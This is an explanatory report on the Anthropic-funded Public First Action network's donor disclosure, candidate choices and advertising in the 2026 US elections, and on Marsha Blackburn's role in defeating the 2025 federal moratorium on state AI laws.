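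Public First Action declined to comment on its donors, as a general policy. Cohen, then the largest individual donor to the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is right that it is common. The super PACs closest to both parties' congressional leaders reported record donations from affiliated nonprofits in 2026, according to a Washington Sun article quoted in Political Wire's *Super PACs Still Awash in ‘Dark Money’* (2026). But common practice is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to disclose more than the law requires. Public First Action could have published its larger donors' names with their consent.

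The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that wants stricter disclosure laws, has criticised the AI industry's spending as a whole. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups, and named Anthropic among the givers. It described the money as part of "an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance the donors' preferred policies. That description fits Amodei's $1 million, but it fits the company's gifts only if the limit on their use failed or the gifts freed other money for campaigns.

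In May, the center also filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, the two party arms of the rival network, Leading the Future. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the allegation that they paid for goods and services through shell companies to conceal how they were spending their money. Leading the Future's critics want to know who received that money, and the complaint alleges that hiding this broke the law. Public First Action's critics want to know who its donors are, which it can legally keep private.

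### What "Anthropic-funded" can accurately mean

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. That is at most about two-fifths of what the nonprofit had raised by late July, counting the $80 million it reported in June and Anthropic's second gift.

The label "Anthropic-backed" is less accurate for the super PACs. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described the committee spending $450,000 on Bores as "backed by Anthropic PBC". No super PAC in the network has reported a donation from Anthropic, and the company says its money could not have reached them through the nonprofit. "Partly funded by Anthropic employees" would be correct for all three.

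The phrase "Anthropic-backed candidate" goes further by implying that the company chose to support a particular person. Sledge avoided this problem in October by reporting Amodei's $1 million donation to the super PAC network separately from the company's gifts to the nonprofit and mentioning the limit on those gifts.

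## The selection criteria and the candidates' records on AI

Public First Action says it supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, but it has not published what a candidate must have done to qualify. Its stated priorities are broad, and some candidates fit them better than others. Senator Pete Ricketts had introduced a bill on AI chip exports before the network spent anything on him. Alexandra Mealer, a Texas Republican, said she wanted to help turn President Trump's AI plan into law, although that plan would override many of the state laws the group wants to protect.

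### The four priorities

Anthropic listed Public First Action's four policy priorities in February, when it announced its first donation:

- Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, should let the public see how they manage the risks.
- Congress should pass a strong federal framework for AI, and it should not override state laws unless it enacts stronger safeguards.
- The United States should control exports of AI chips to stay ahead of its "authoritarian adversaries".
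- Regulation should concentrate on the most pressing dangers, which are biological weapons and cyberattacks made with the help of AI.

The group's aim on federal law is the most open to interpretation. Brad Carson told CNBC in July that if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". A candidate can therefore call for a single national law and still agree with the group if the law is strong enough, though Carson did not say how strong it would have to be. Leading the Future also accepts some safeguards, such as protections for children, so a candidate who promises only "sensible national rules" could satisfy either network.

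Other versions of the list differ. In the spring, The Texas Tribune found that the group's website prioritized preserving state authority over AI and protecting whistleblowers who expose dangerous activity at AI companies. The website also called for developers of advanced AI to tell lawmakers and other authorities in advance what they were doing. In June, Chris Stewart gave a shorter list, saying the issue came down to "privacy, protecting children and testing models before they're released" (Deseret News, *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah’s backyard*, 2026). His list leaves out chip exports, although some of his super PAC's first advertisements supported Ricketts, who was known for his work on that issue.

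The group has so many priorities that almost any candidate who has spoken about AI will match at least one. To show that the group applied a consistent standard, one would need to know which priorities were essential and how it treated candidates who supported some and rejected others.

### A questionnaire without published answers

Public First Action planned to use a questionnaire to compare candidates. In February it said it would send the questionnaire to people running for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The questions covered transparency, children's safety, effects on workers, national security risks, whistleblower protections and how federal and state governments should divide responsibility for AI.

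No completed questionnaire, scoring method or candidate scorecard is publicly known, so voters cannot check whether the backed candidates gave better answers than their opponents, or answered at all.

The group also interviewed candidates. Stewart told Deseret News that Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah was interviewed about AI legislation, like any other candidate, before his super PAC endorsed her. His account suggests that policy played some part in the process, but neither he nor Maloy has published her answers.

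### Why the network backs both parties

The network needs votes from both parties to get what it wants from Congress. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held that many seats in recent years. Republicans controlled the House throughout 2026, and their majority leader, Steve Scalise, told CNBC that overriding state AI laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do". A Republican who disagreed with Scalise could be more useful to Public First Action than another Democrat, because many Democrats already opposed overriding state laws without federal safeguards.

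Stewart also argues that the issue isn't very partisan. He called AI regulation "an 80/20 issue", citing surveys in which 80 per cent of voters wanted government guardrails even if they slowed development. Gage describes the network's view similarly, writing that "both parties have to own the issue".

The cryptocurrency industry had already shown that this strategy could work. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on candidates of both parties in 2024, and Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. Leading the Future follows the same model. The Campaign Legal Center says such spending threatens democracy because it lets an industry promote its policies "regardless of political affiliation" and drown out ordinary voters. That criticism also applies to the Public First network's methods, even if most voters share its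 aims.

The network has a separate super PAC for each party, which also lets it adapt its message. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the network's advertisements could appear favourable to Trump or critical of him, depending on the audience.

### The $15 million conservative project

Public First Action began a $15 million project in July to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives. The first advertisements, about Hawley, Cotton, Moody and Donalds, accounted for more than $7 million of that, according to the Washington Examiner.

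Two of the four had introduced bills that closely matched the group's aims. In 2025 Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. Cotton's Chip Security Act, from the same year, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, making smuggling easier to detect.

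Public First Action's support for Donalds is harder to explain on policy grounds, because Leading the Future, which disagrees with it about state AI laws, had already committed $5 million to his campaign for governor. Public First Action may have wanted to keep a likely governor from siding fully with its rival, or it may have agreed with him on a narrower issue such as child safety. The group has not published enough about its reasons to show which explanation is correct.

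Accounts also differ on who was paying for the project. The Examiner called it an initiative of the nonprofit Public First Action. Fox News' *Two House races take center stage* (2026) attributed the $15 million "election effort" to Defending Our Values PAC and named House candidates Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida as its first beneficiaries. Both accounts could be right if the project combined issue advertisements with campaign spending. In that case, up to $2.6 million of the $15 million already appears in federal filings as spending for Marques and Singer and against Singer's opponent Daniel Franzese, leaving less for issue advertisements.

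Fox News also incorrectly called Marques and Singer the super PAC's first campaign investments. The PAC had been reporting spending on other Republicans since February.

### Ricketts and Foushee

Ricketts has the clearest record on a stated priority among the Republicans the super PAC supported. In December 2025 he and the Democratic senator Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act. The bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse, for 30 months, licences to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chips more advanced than those they could already buy. Ricketts was trying to limit the government's discretion while a president of his own party was considering looser controls. Defending Our Values PAC began advertising for him about two months later.

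The bill doesn't show what Ricketts thinks about transparency or state AI laws. In July 2025 he voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the Senate vote was 99 to 1, so his vote is weak evidence of his own views.

Valerie Foushee, a Democratic representative from North Carolina, served on the bipartisan House task force on AI in 2024 and became a co-chair of the House Democrats' new commission on AI and the innovation economy in December 2025. Jobs and Democracy PAC supported her in the March 2026 primary. Her posts made her an unusually influential candidate on AI, but they are weaker evidence that she agreed with the group than a bill would be, because a member can help lead a commission on AI while favouring either light or strict rules.

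### A vote that did not decide the choices

Votes on the moratorium can be used to test the network's choices of House Republicans. On 22 May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that included a 10-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ban came with no federal safeguards, so it did not meet the group's standard for preemption.

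Maloy and Kevin Hern, both of whom the network later supported, voted for the bill. So did Donalds, whom the network praised in July, and Gabe Evans of Colorado, whom it spent nearly $600,000 opposing. Every Democrat who voted, including Foushee, voted against the bill. The vote therefore cannot explain why the network supported Maloy and Hern but opposed Evans.

These Republicans may have voted for the bill without wanting the moratorium, since it also contained Trump's tax cuts and only two House Republicans voted against it. Under a strict test on preemption, the vote would still have counted against Maloy and Hern, and the network has not publicly cited an offsetting bill like Ricketts's for either of them.

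Maloy did take part in a later dispute over state regulation. On 15 February 2026 the White House sent Utah lawmakers a one-line memo opposing House Bill 286, a Republican bill to impose strict transparency and child-safety requirements on large AI developers, according to Mintz's *White House AI Policy Update* (2026). After the memo stopped the bill, Maloy acted as a go-between as Utah's leaders explained their approach to the White House. Stewart said the administration's move had left him "disappointed". Maloy was therefore involved in AI policy before Stewart's super PAC supported her, but her role as a go-between doesn't show that she agreed with Utah's leaders.

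Personal ties may also have helped Maloy. She was chief legal counsel in Stewart's congressional office and won his Utah seat after he resigned in 2023. Stewart therefore knew her better than he could have from an interview or a questionnaire, which could have given him good reason to trust her on AI or led him to favour a former colleague.

### Evans's opponent and Scott Wiener

The record of Evans's opponent, Manny Rutinel, better explains the network's spending in Colorado. As a state representative, Rutinel was a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 205, which was written to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. The law had little to do with biological weapons or cyberattacks, but a federal moratorium would have stopped Colorado from enforcing it. Evans sat on the House committee that wrote the moratorium.

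Scott Wiener, whom the network helped only indirectly, has a record closer to its main priority. He wrote California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The network's criteria would be much easier to identify if it had spent only on candidates with records like his, but few such candidates were running for Congress.

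### Candidates with statements but no votes

The evidence for three Texas candidates consists of campaign promises, all reported by The Texas Tribune.

Colin Allred, a Democrat who left the House before the moratorium vote, had a campaign chatbot powered by Anthropic's Claude. When asked about AI, it listed export controls on semiconductors, a federal framework that would leave state rules in place, and renewable energy for data centres. The first two closely match the group's priorities. The chatbot was in use by the March primary, but Jobs and Democracy PAC began supporting Allred in late February, so the answers may not predate the PAC's support.

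Allred's opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, had also called on Congress to create a regulatory framework for AI. The two candidates may therefore have had similar general views, although Allred was more specific about protecting state laws. Johnson mainly criticized the chatbot, which she said spread misinformation about Allred's record.

Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, called for stronger chip export controls and better security at AI laboratories on his campaign website. He also supported AI and cryptocurrency development and more investment in energy infrastructure. He can reasonably claim to agree with Public First Action on national security, but the report about his website came after Defending Our Values PAC had spent nearly $480,000 on his first primary.

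Mealer's statement is the hardest to reconcile with the stated criteria. She called for "clear, uniform regulations across the country" that provided safeguards while allowing innovation, and said she wanted to help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and create a "minimally burdensome national standard". The super PAC had already spent about $234,000 on Mealer by then, and later spent much more.

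Carson's openness to preemption under a comprehensive federal law might leave room for Mealer's position, but the framework called for light national rules, and the February priorities allow preemption only in exchange for stronger rules. Either the network did not consider preemption decisive, or Mealer told it something privately that her public statement left out. The group's February advertising of Marsha Blackburn's proposal for a national AI framework also suggests some flexibility.

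### How the evidence compares

The table sorts the 13 candidates the super PACs supported, except Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. It places the strongest evidence first.

| Candidate | Best-documented evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Ricketts | Introduced a bill to restrict AI chip exports | Clear record |
| Valerie Foushee | Served on a House AI task force and co-chaired her party's AI commission | Clear record of work on AI, less clear on policy |
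| Celeste Maloy | Go-between in Utah's dispute with the White House, but voted for the bill containing the moratorium | Mixed record |
| Kevin Hern | Voted for the bill containing the moratorium | One vote against the stated criteria |
| Colin Allred | Promised to protect state AI laws and restrict chip exports | Statements only |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Promised chip controls and better security at AI laboratories | Statements only |
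| Alexandra Mealer | Supported uniform national rules and Trump's framework | Statements only, partly against the criteria |
| Rhett Marques | Sat in the Alabama legislature | Position on AI not established |
| John Cowan, Scott Singer, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks | No service in Congress or a state legislature | Statements at most |

None of the four candidates in the last row could have voted on a state or federal AI law. Singer was mayor of Boca Raton, Cowan is a neurosurgeon, Poindexter served on a city council and Brooks led a firefighters' union. Any of them may have given Public First Action detailed promises in an interview or questionnaire, but those promises would be easier to abandon than a position they had already backed with a vote. As a state legislator, Marques had more opportunity to build a record.

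On this evidence, only Ricketts had clearly acted on one of the four priorities before the network began supporting him. Foushee had worked on AI for at least two years, and Bores would be a third candidate with a substantial record. The group describes its candidates as supporters of AI safeguards, which may be accurate for the others too, but for most of them the description depends on promises rather than actions in office.

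### Other explanations for the choices

Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that AI super PACs were trying to "elect kindred spirits" rather than change opponents' minds. That description fits Ricketts and Bores well but Mealer poorly, and it is almost impossible to test for the newcomers.

The network may also have preferred likely winners. According to CNBC, every candidate it had supported except Bores had won by early July. Several were sitting members of Congress, who usually win their primaries. The network reduced its risk with Cowan by waiting until Georgia's primary had narrowed the field to two. Defending Our Values PAC reported making its first purchase for his runoff on 22 May, three days after the primary. But a group concerned mainly with its winning record would not have put more than half its money into Bores's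 difficult race.

Public First Action may have chosen some candidates, especially Foushee, for their influence in Congress. One of its issue advertisements was about Josh Gottheimer, another co-chair of the Democratic commission. However, only four of the 13 candidates were in Congress when the group supported them. Roberts noted that PAC money does not decide who gets powerful positions there, so new members may have little say over AI policy.

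Party balance clearly mattered, because the network needed candidates for both of its party super PACs, but it also led to contradictory efforts. A person familiar with Defending Our Values PAC's plans told Fox News that the PAC saw the Marques and Singer races as key opportunities to preserve the Republican majority in the House. But Jobs and Democracy PAC was trying to unseat Evans, which would have helped Democrats win that majority. Control of the House therefore cannot have been the network's overall goal, though it was a useful argument for a Republican audience.

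Supporting a candidate with little record on AI could still influence other politicians. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, told the Tribune that heavy spending makes policymakers listen to an industry and may make them afraid of angering it. He was speaking generally about AI companies' spending, but the same reasoning would apply to a network that wants stricter rules. A Republican who saw Public First Action help other Republicans might worry less about supporting safeguards, even if the candidates it helped had never written an AI bill.

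The network seems to have looked for candidates who would accept some AI safeguards, then chosen among them by party, the state of the race and, in Maloy's case, perhaps personal trust. This would explain why it backed both Ricketts and Mealer, whereas a strict test based on the four priorities would explain only Ricketts.

### Whether the agenda favours Anthropic

Some critics believe the policies themselves serve Anthropic's commercial interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was shaping the industry's rules to benefit itself. He said Anthropic was encouraging state regulation that harmed start-ups. Public First Action did not yet exist, but it later adopted many of the policies he was criticising.

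The argument is that strict rules could protect Anthropic from new competitors, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily pay for lawyers, safety tests and public reports, while a start-up may not be able to. Gage attributes this view to the rival network's supporters, who believe that regulation "entrenches incumbents and helps China". Citation Needed summarises the criticism as a suggestion that Anthropic is "pushing policies that would benefit its business".

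Phil Lyman, Maloy's opponent in Utah, made a similar argument about her, presenting the super PAC's support as proof that she was part of Anthropic's effort to influence regulation. He told Deseret News, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Maloy replied that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and was focused on her conservative record.

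In February, Anthropic denied that the policies were for its own benefit, writing that "effective AI governance means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that transparency rules should apply only to companies developing the most powerful and dangerous models, so that the rules would not hold back smaller developers.

The limit is a good answer to the concern about start-ups. California's Senate Bill 53, which Anthropic endorsed, similarly reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company would face few of its costs. The limit is a less convincing answer to the concern about competitors of Anthropic's own size. If Anthropic already publishes the safety information a law requires, complying will cost it less than it will cost a rival that must start from nothing. More scrutiny of the whole industry could therefore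 still give Anthropic an advantage.

Other parts of the agenda don't clearly favour Anthropic over its American competitors. Chip export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to compete, but that helps OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Whistleblower protections would help Anthropic's employees expose misconduct there. Opposing preemption leaves the company subject to different rules in different states.

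Anthropic's interest in elections predated the network. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* reports that co-founder Jack Clark said in September 2025 that the company was "actively working" on a super PAC strategy to bring more supporters of regulation to Washington. This makes it less likely that the company donated without caring who won. But it does not show that Anthropic chose the candidates, and Mealer's selection is evidence that the company did not closely control the choice, since she supported a plan at odds with its stated position on state laws.

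## What the advertisements told voters

Most of the Public First network's advertisements for House candidates did not mention AI. They tended to present Democrats as opponents of Donald Trump and Republicans as his allies, so they looked much like other party advertising. The main exceptions were the advertisements for Pete Ricketts, some of those for Alex Bores, and the ones Public First Action bought itself.

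### Bellingcat's study of online videos

On 2 November, the day before the election, the investigative group Bellingcat published Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns for or against candidates. She took her examples from the Google Ads Transparency Center, a public database of advertisements on Google's services, and limited her search to political videos shown in the United States between 1 January and 23 October. She used FEC filings to trace the super PACs behind the videos to the two rival AI networks, and looked at how each network addressed voters of each party.

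Koltai compared two Texas videos from the Public First network, neither of which mentioned AI. Defending Our Values PAC's video for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz appeared to support Trump, while Jobs and Democracy PAC's video for the Democrat Colin Allred appeared to criticize Trump.

Koltai found the same pattern in videos from Leading the Future. Its Democratic arm, Think Big, told Utah voters they could trust Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" (Trump's political movement). Its Republican arm, American Mission, called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". These videos did not mention AI either. None of the four videos showed that the two networks want opposite things from Congress.

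A study based on Google's database covers only part of what voters saw. For each advertisement, the database gives the sponsor, the approximate cost, how long it ran, the demographic groups it targeted and roughly how many people it reached, according to a Tufts University library guide. It does not include videos that ran only on Facebook or Instagram, broadcast television spots that never appeared online, or mailed leaflets. The network relied heavily on television in some races, such as Kevin Hern's in Oklahoma. A group may run the same video on television and YouTube, so the database probably contains some of the television advertising, but it can't show how much.

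Other collections have different gaps. Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, says its online library of advertisements from ten tech-funded groups, *AI Super PACs* (2026), cannot catalogue all of their digital advertising. For a separate study, the organisation searched the closed captions of television broadcasts. This method finds spots missing from Google's database, but the monitoring service it used does not cover every station or record streaming television. None of these sources collects mailers, although The Texas Tribune reported that AI super PACs were paying for them in Texas.

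### Advertisements that mentioned AI

Ricketts was one of the first two politicians for whom the network announced advertising. Birnbaum reported before the advertisement ran that Public First Action had said in February that Defending Our Values PAC would promote his support for export controls to keep AI chips away from China and other adversaries. Ricketts had introduced a bill on the subject, which the super PAC could present to Nebraska Republicans as a matter of national security without asking them to favour regulation in general.

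The nonprofit's own advertising was more direct. On 23 February it began warning people in northern New Jersey that Congress could leave them vulnerable to harm from AI. The advertisement opened with AI-generated pictures of women smiling on social media, next to AI-generated headlines, according to *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (2026), a New York Times report. This was probably the advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer, whose district is in that part of the state. The nonprofit also advertised Marsha Blackburn's work on children's online safety, and its July advertisements praised four Republicans who, in its view, had backed AI safeguards.

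The nonprofit and the super PACs probably advertised differently because they had different aims. Public First Action has to spend much of its money on something other than elections, and an advertisement about AI policy counts towards that more easily than one about a candidate's character. A super PAC can concentrate on elections and choose whatever subject seems most likely to win votes. In New York, Jobs and Democracy PAC did choose AI for one advertisement, which praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act.

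### Advertisements that left it out

In North Carolina, Jobs and Democracy PAC spent its first $280,000 for Valerie Foushee on a television advertisement, Pellegrini de Paur and Bohl reported for the local newspaper INDY Week. The advertisement did not mention AI. It presented her as a progressive who fought immigration raids and held Trump accountable, according to *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of a February NBC News report.

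A dispute in Foushee's district over a proposed AI data centre may explain the omission. Her main opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a moratorium on such projects. Foushee said that she did not personally support the data centre but trusted local officials to decide. An advertisement about her expertise in AI could have reminded voters of the dispute, in which Allam had the simpler position.

De La Cruz and Allred were more open about AI than the super PACs supporting them. Both raised it in their own campaigns, and De La Cruz even favoured chip export controls, the policy that Defending Our Values PAC had promoted in support of Ricketts.

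Defending Our Values PAC also left AI out of its February advertising for Alexandra Mealer, an Army veteran running in Texas.

In Utah, an advertisement for Celeste Maloy relied on an endorsement: "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" In *'I got crushed'*, a June report for the Los Angeles Times, Wieder quoted the line as an example of how generic the AI industry's advertising had become. The advertisement appealed to Utah Republicans' loyalty to Trump, but the network explained its choice to the newspaper by calling Maloy "someone who's worked the issue" of AI regulation.

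The NBC report's headline described the industry's advertisements as "about everything except AI". This was true of the industry network's early House advertising in Texas and North Carolina, but not of its advertising in Nebraska and New Jersey. In June, Wieder still wrote that both networks had largely avoided the subject outside New York.

### Whether the two super PACs contradicted each other

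Jobs and Democracy PAC praised Foushee for opposing Trump, while Defending Our Values PAC presented Trump's approval as a reason to elect Maloy. Both super PACs got most of their money from the same nonprofit.

Few voters would have seen both videos, because De La Cruz was running in the San Antonio area and Allred in Dallas, and each video was aimed at a party primary. Mentioning Trump was also common in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) reports that he came up in 55 per cent of broadcast television ad airings for House and Senate races from January 2025 to June 2026. The share was more than 70 per cent for advertisements supporting Republicans and 50 per cent for those supporting Democrats.

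The contradiction is harder to dismiss in Maloy's case, because Trump's position on AI regulation conflicted with the network's. His White House had opposed Utah's AI transparency bill and wanted Congress to override state laws. A voter who chose Maloy because Trump trusted her might reasonably have expected her to support his AI policy too.

On AI, both committees asked voters to distrust rich people in the technology industry, and each described them as people its own party would dislike. Defending Our Values PAC argued that conservatives should shape AI policy instead of leaving it to Silicon Valley executives, as Fox News reported in July. In New York, Jobs and Democracy PAC attacked "right-wing billionaires".

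### The complaint that voters were misled

Allam made the complaint most forcefully. The American Prospect (2026) reports that she said at a February press conference that the AI industry was trying to clean up its image by getting involved in her race under the name Jobs and Democracy PAC. "They think we can't see right through it, but we do," she said.

A political advertisement must state who paid for it, but the name "Jobs and Democracy PAC" reveals very little and could belong to a trade union or a voting-rights group. A viewer who looked up the committee's filings would have found that most of its money came from Public First Action, which does not name its donors. The viewer would have had to read the news or see an opponent's advertisement to learn that the sponsor cared about AI.

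In the last week of the campaign, Allam ran an advertisement telling voters that AI-backed super PACs were paying for nearly $2 million of advertising for Foushee. It linked the money to "the same AI corporation who powered Trump's attacks on Iran". Allam bought time for it during a college basketball game between Duke and North Carolina State, according to NOTUS's *Iran Is the Closing Message in a Contested Democratic Primary*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the military used Anthropic's tools in the strikes. The advertisement gave voters relevant information that Foushee's supporters had left out, but it was also misleading, because Foushee had opposed the strikes and Anthropic says its donation could not pay for election advertising.

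Responding to the general criticism, Carson told NBC in a statement that AI was not "the first thing on every voter's mind" at election time, and that people were worried about the cost of living, corruption and an economy that worked for technology billionaires. He considered those concerns "inseparable from AI" and said the network supported candidates who had thought about what was coming. NBC News Clone noted that groups concerned with Israel, cryptocurrency and the environment have long advertised on whatever subject is most likely to win the race, hoping to get the policy they want once their candidate is in office.

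Carson's answer explains why a campaign advertisement might not open with AI, but not why so many left the subject out completely. If AI and the cost of living are inseparable, a 30-second advertisement could have connected them, and many candidates did connect them later in the year. Leaving AI out also hurts the network, because when a candidate wins after advertisements about immigration raids, the network can't point to the result as proof that voters wanted AI safeguards.

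### Data centres in the autumn campaign

AI became a common subject of political advertising over the summer, mostly because of data centres. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) carried an NPR analysis of figures from AdImpact, which tracks political advertising. The number of advertisements mentioning data centres rose from a handful in January to 62 in June and about 164 in August. By then, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on them, split almost evenly between the parties. About $32 million of that went to races for governor, since states have far more say than Congress over where companies can build data centres.

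Candidates of both parties complained about tax breaks and higher electricity bills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one Texas advertisement began with someone typing "Why is my electric bill going up?" into a chatbot. In Florida, a committee supporting Byron Donalds spent over $2.5 million on an advertisement in which he promised to protect families from data centres that "jack up utility rates". Both AI networks had supported Donalds.

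Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which campaigns ran advertisements about what it called tech accountability between July and the end of October. Democratic campaigns did so more than four times as often as Republican ones. The count is a rough measure of interest in AI, because the search terms included "surveillance" and "online safety", and the group wanted to show that its cause was popular. One advertisement it cites attacked Ricketts for supporting tax giveaways to Meta, although the network had promoted him in February as a senator willing to restrain the AI industry. Another attacked Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican backed by Leading the Future, for receiving help from an AI super PAC.

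This attention partly supported Carson's argument that people would become interested in AI because of the cost of living, but it did not mean that campaigns had taken up Public First Action's agenda. None of the group's four priorities concerns electricity bills or the location of data centres, and few voters would have connected a complaint about utility rates with safety tests for advanced AI models.

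The network played little part in the change because it did nearly all of its candidate advertising in primaries and runoffs. Sledge linked the AI industry's reduced spending in the autumn to public anger. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Jobs and Democracy PAC had little money left by the end of September, which explains its own reduced spending at least as well.

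Leading the Future's allies had more money to spend and began to defend data centres openly. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the network, had about $50 million available when it announced a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

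## Marsha Blackburn and the Tennessee governor's race

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, won the governorship of Tennessee on 3 November 2026 with 45.5 per cent of the vote. She was one of the first two politicians Public First Action promoted, and she had led the Senate vote that stopped the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. The group's only known help was an issue advertisement announced almost nine months before the election, when she led her primary by about 50 points. By then Blackburn had published a plan that would override some state AI laws.

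### How the moratorium failed

The House's ten-year moratorium covered every state. The Senate version, which Ted Cruz of Texas championed, applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the money.

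Blackburn objected, as did 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. She then negotiated with Cruz, and at the end of June 2025 they announced a compromise. It cut the ban to five years and let states keep regulating child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. It also exempted laws on people's images and likenesses, according to the IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

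That exception mattered in Tennessee because of the ELVIS Act, a 2024 state law that restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. Nashville's country music industry had championed the law, and the negotiators added language to protect it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

Critics thought the exceptions were too weak. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee argued that technology companies could challenge almost any exempt law in court as "overly burdensome". A state law on children's safety might then have remained on the books while a judge decided whether it was too burdensome for the companies.

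Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing it. On the evening of Monday 30 June, she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in filing an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate approved it 99 to 1 at around 4:30 the next morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

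The contest had been close despite the lopsided result. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, and the IAPP counted Blackburn among four Republicans who had spoken out against the moratorium. Those four and the 47 members of the Democratic caucus made 51 votes, just enough to delete it. If Blackburn had kept to the compromise and no one else had changed position, the vote would have been tied, and a tied amendment fails. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out.

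### Why she changed her mind

Blackburn said the provision could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She argued that Congress should first pass federal protections, and that until then "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", as quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. The protections she wanted included the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had introduced with the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal in 2022. The bill would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

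Blackburn also defended the states' record on performers' rights. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* (2025) quotes her as saying that states were the ones "protecting our entertainers". The argument also suited her politically, since she began her campaign for governor in August 2025 and Tennessee has a powerful music industry.

Cruz gave a different explanation, saying that President Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that "outside interests" had opposed it. The two accounts are compatible because state officials and child-safety groups had pressed senators to reject the moratorium, and Blackburn shared many of their concerns.

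In her statement, Blackburn objected to overriding state laws before Congress had put anything in their place, but she did not reject preemption itself. Public First Action takes a similar position.

### Her plan for one federal rulebook

On 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump signed an executive order seeking a national AI standard, Blackburn published a summary of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The bill would create "one federal rulebook" for AI, according to her office's announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

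According to the longer summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the plan would override state rules on how developers of frontier models manage catastrophic risk, and "largely" override state laws on digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or likeness. Generally applicable laws, such as ordinary negligence law, would remain in force.

California's Senate Bill 53, the safety law that Scott Wiener wrote, would probably fall under the first provision. The second covers the same subject as the ELVIS Act. The word "largely" leaves room for exceptions, so it is unclear from the summary whether Tennessee's law would survive intact.

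The December plan appears to meet Public First Action's condition that preemption come only with stronger safeguards. Large frontier developers would have to manage catastrophic risks under written protocols, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Those duties resemble California's, but the plan would go further by requiring developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. State attorneys general and private citizens could sue developers over defective designs.

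The law firm Jones Walker noted the gap between the plan's deregulatory language and the amount of regulation it contained. But the summary does not specify some important details, including how large a developer must be before the rules apply. The plan would also take away states' power to adopt stricter rules on catastrophic risk, even if the federal rules proved weak.

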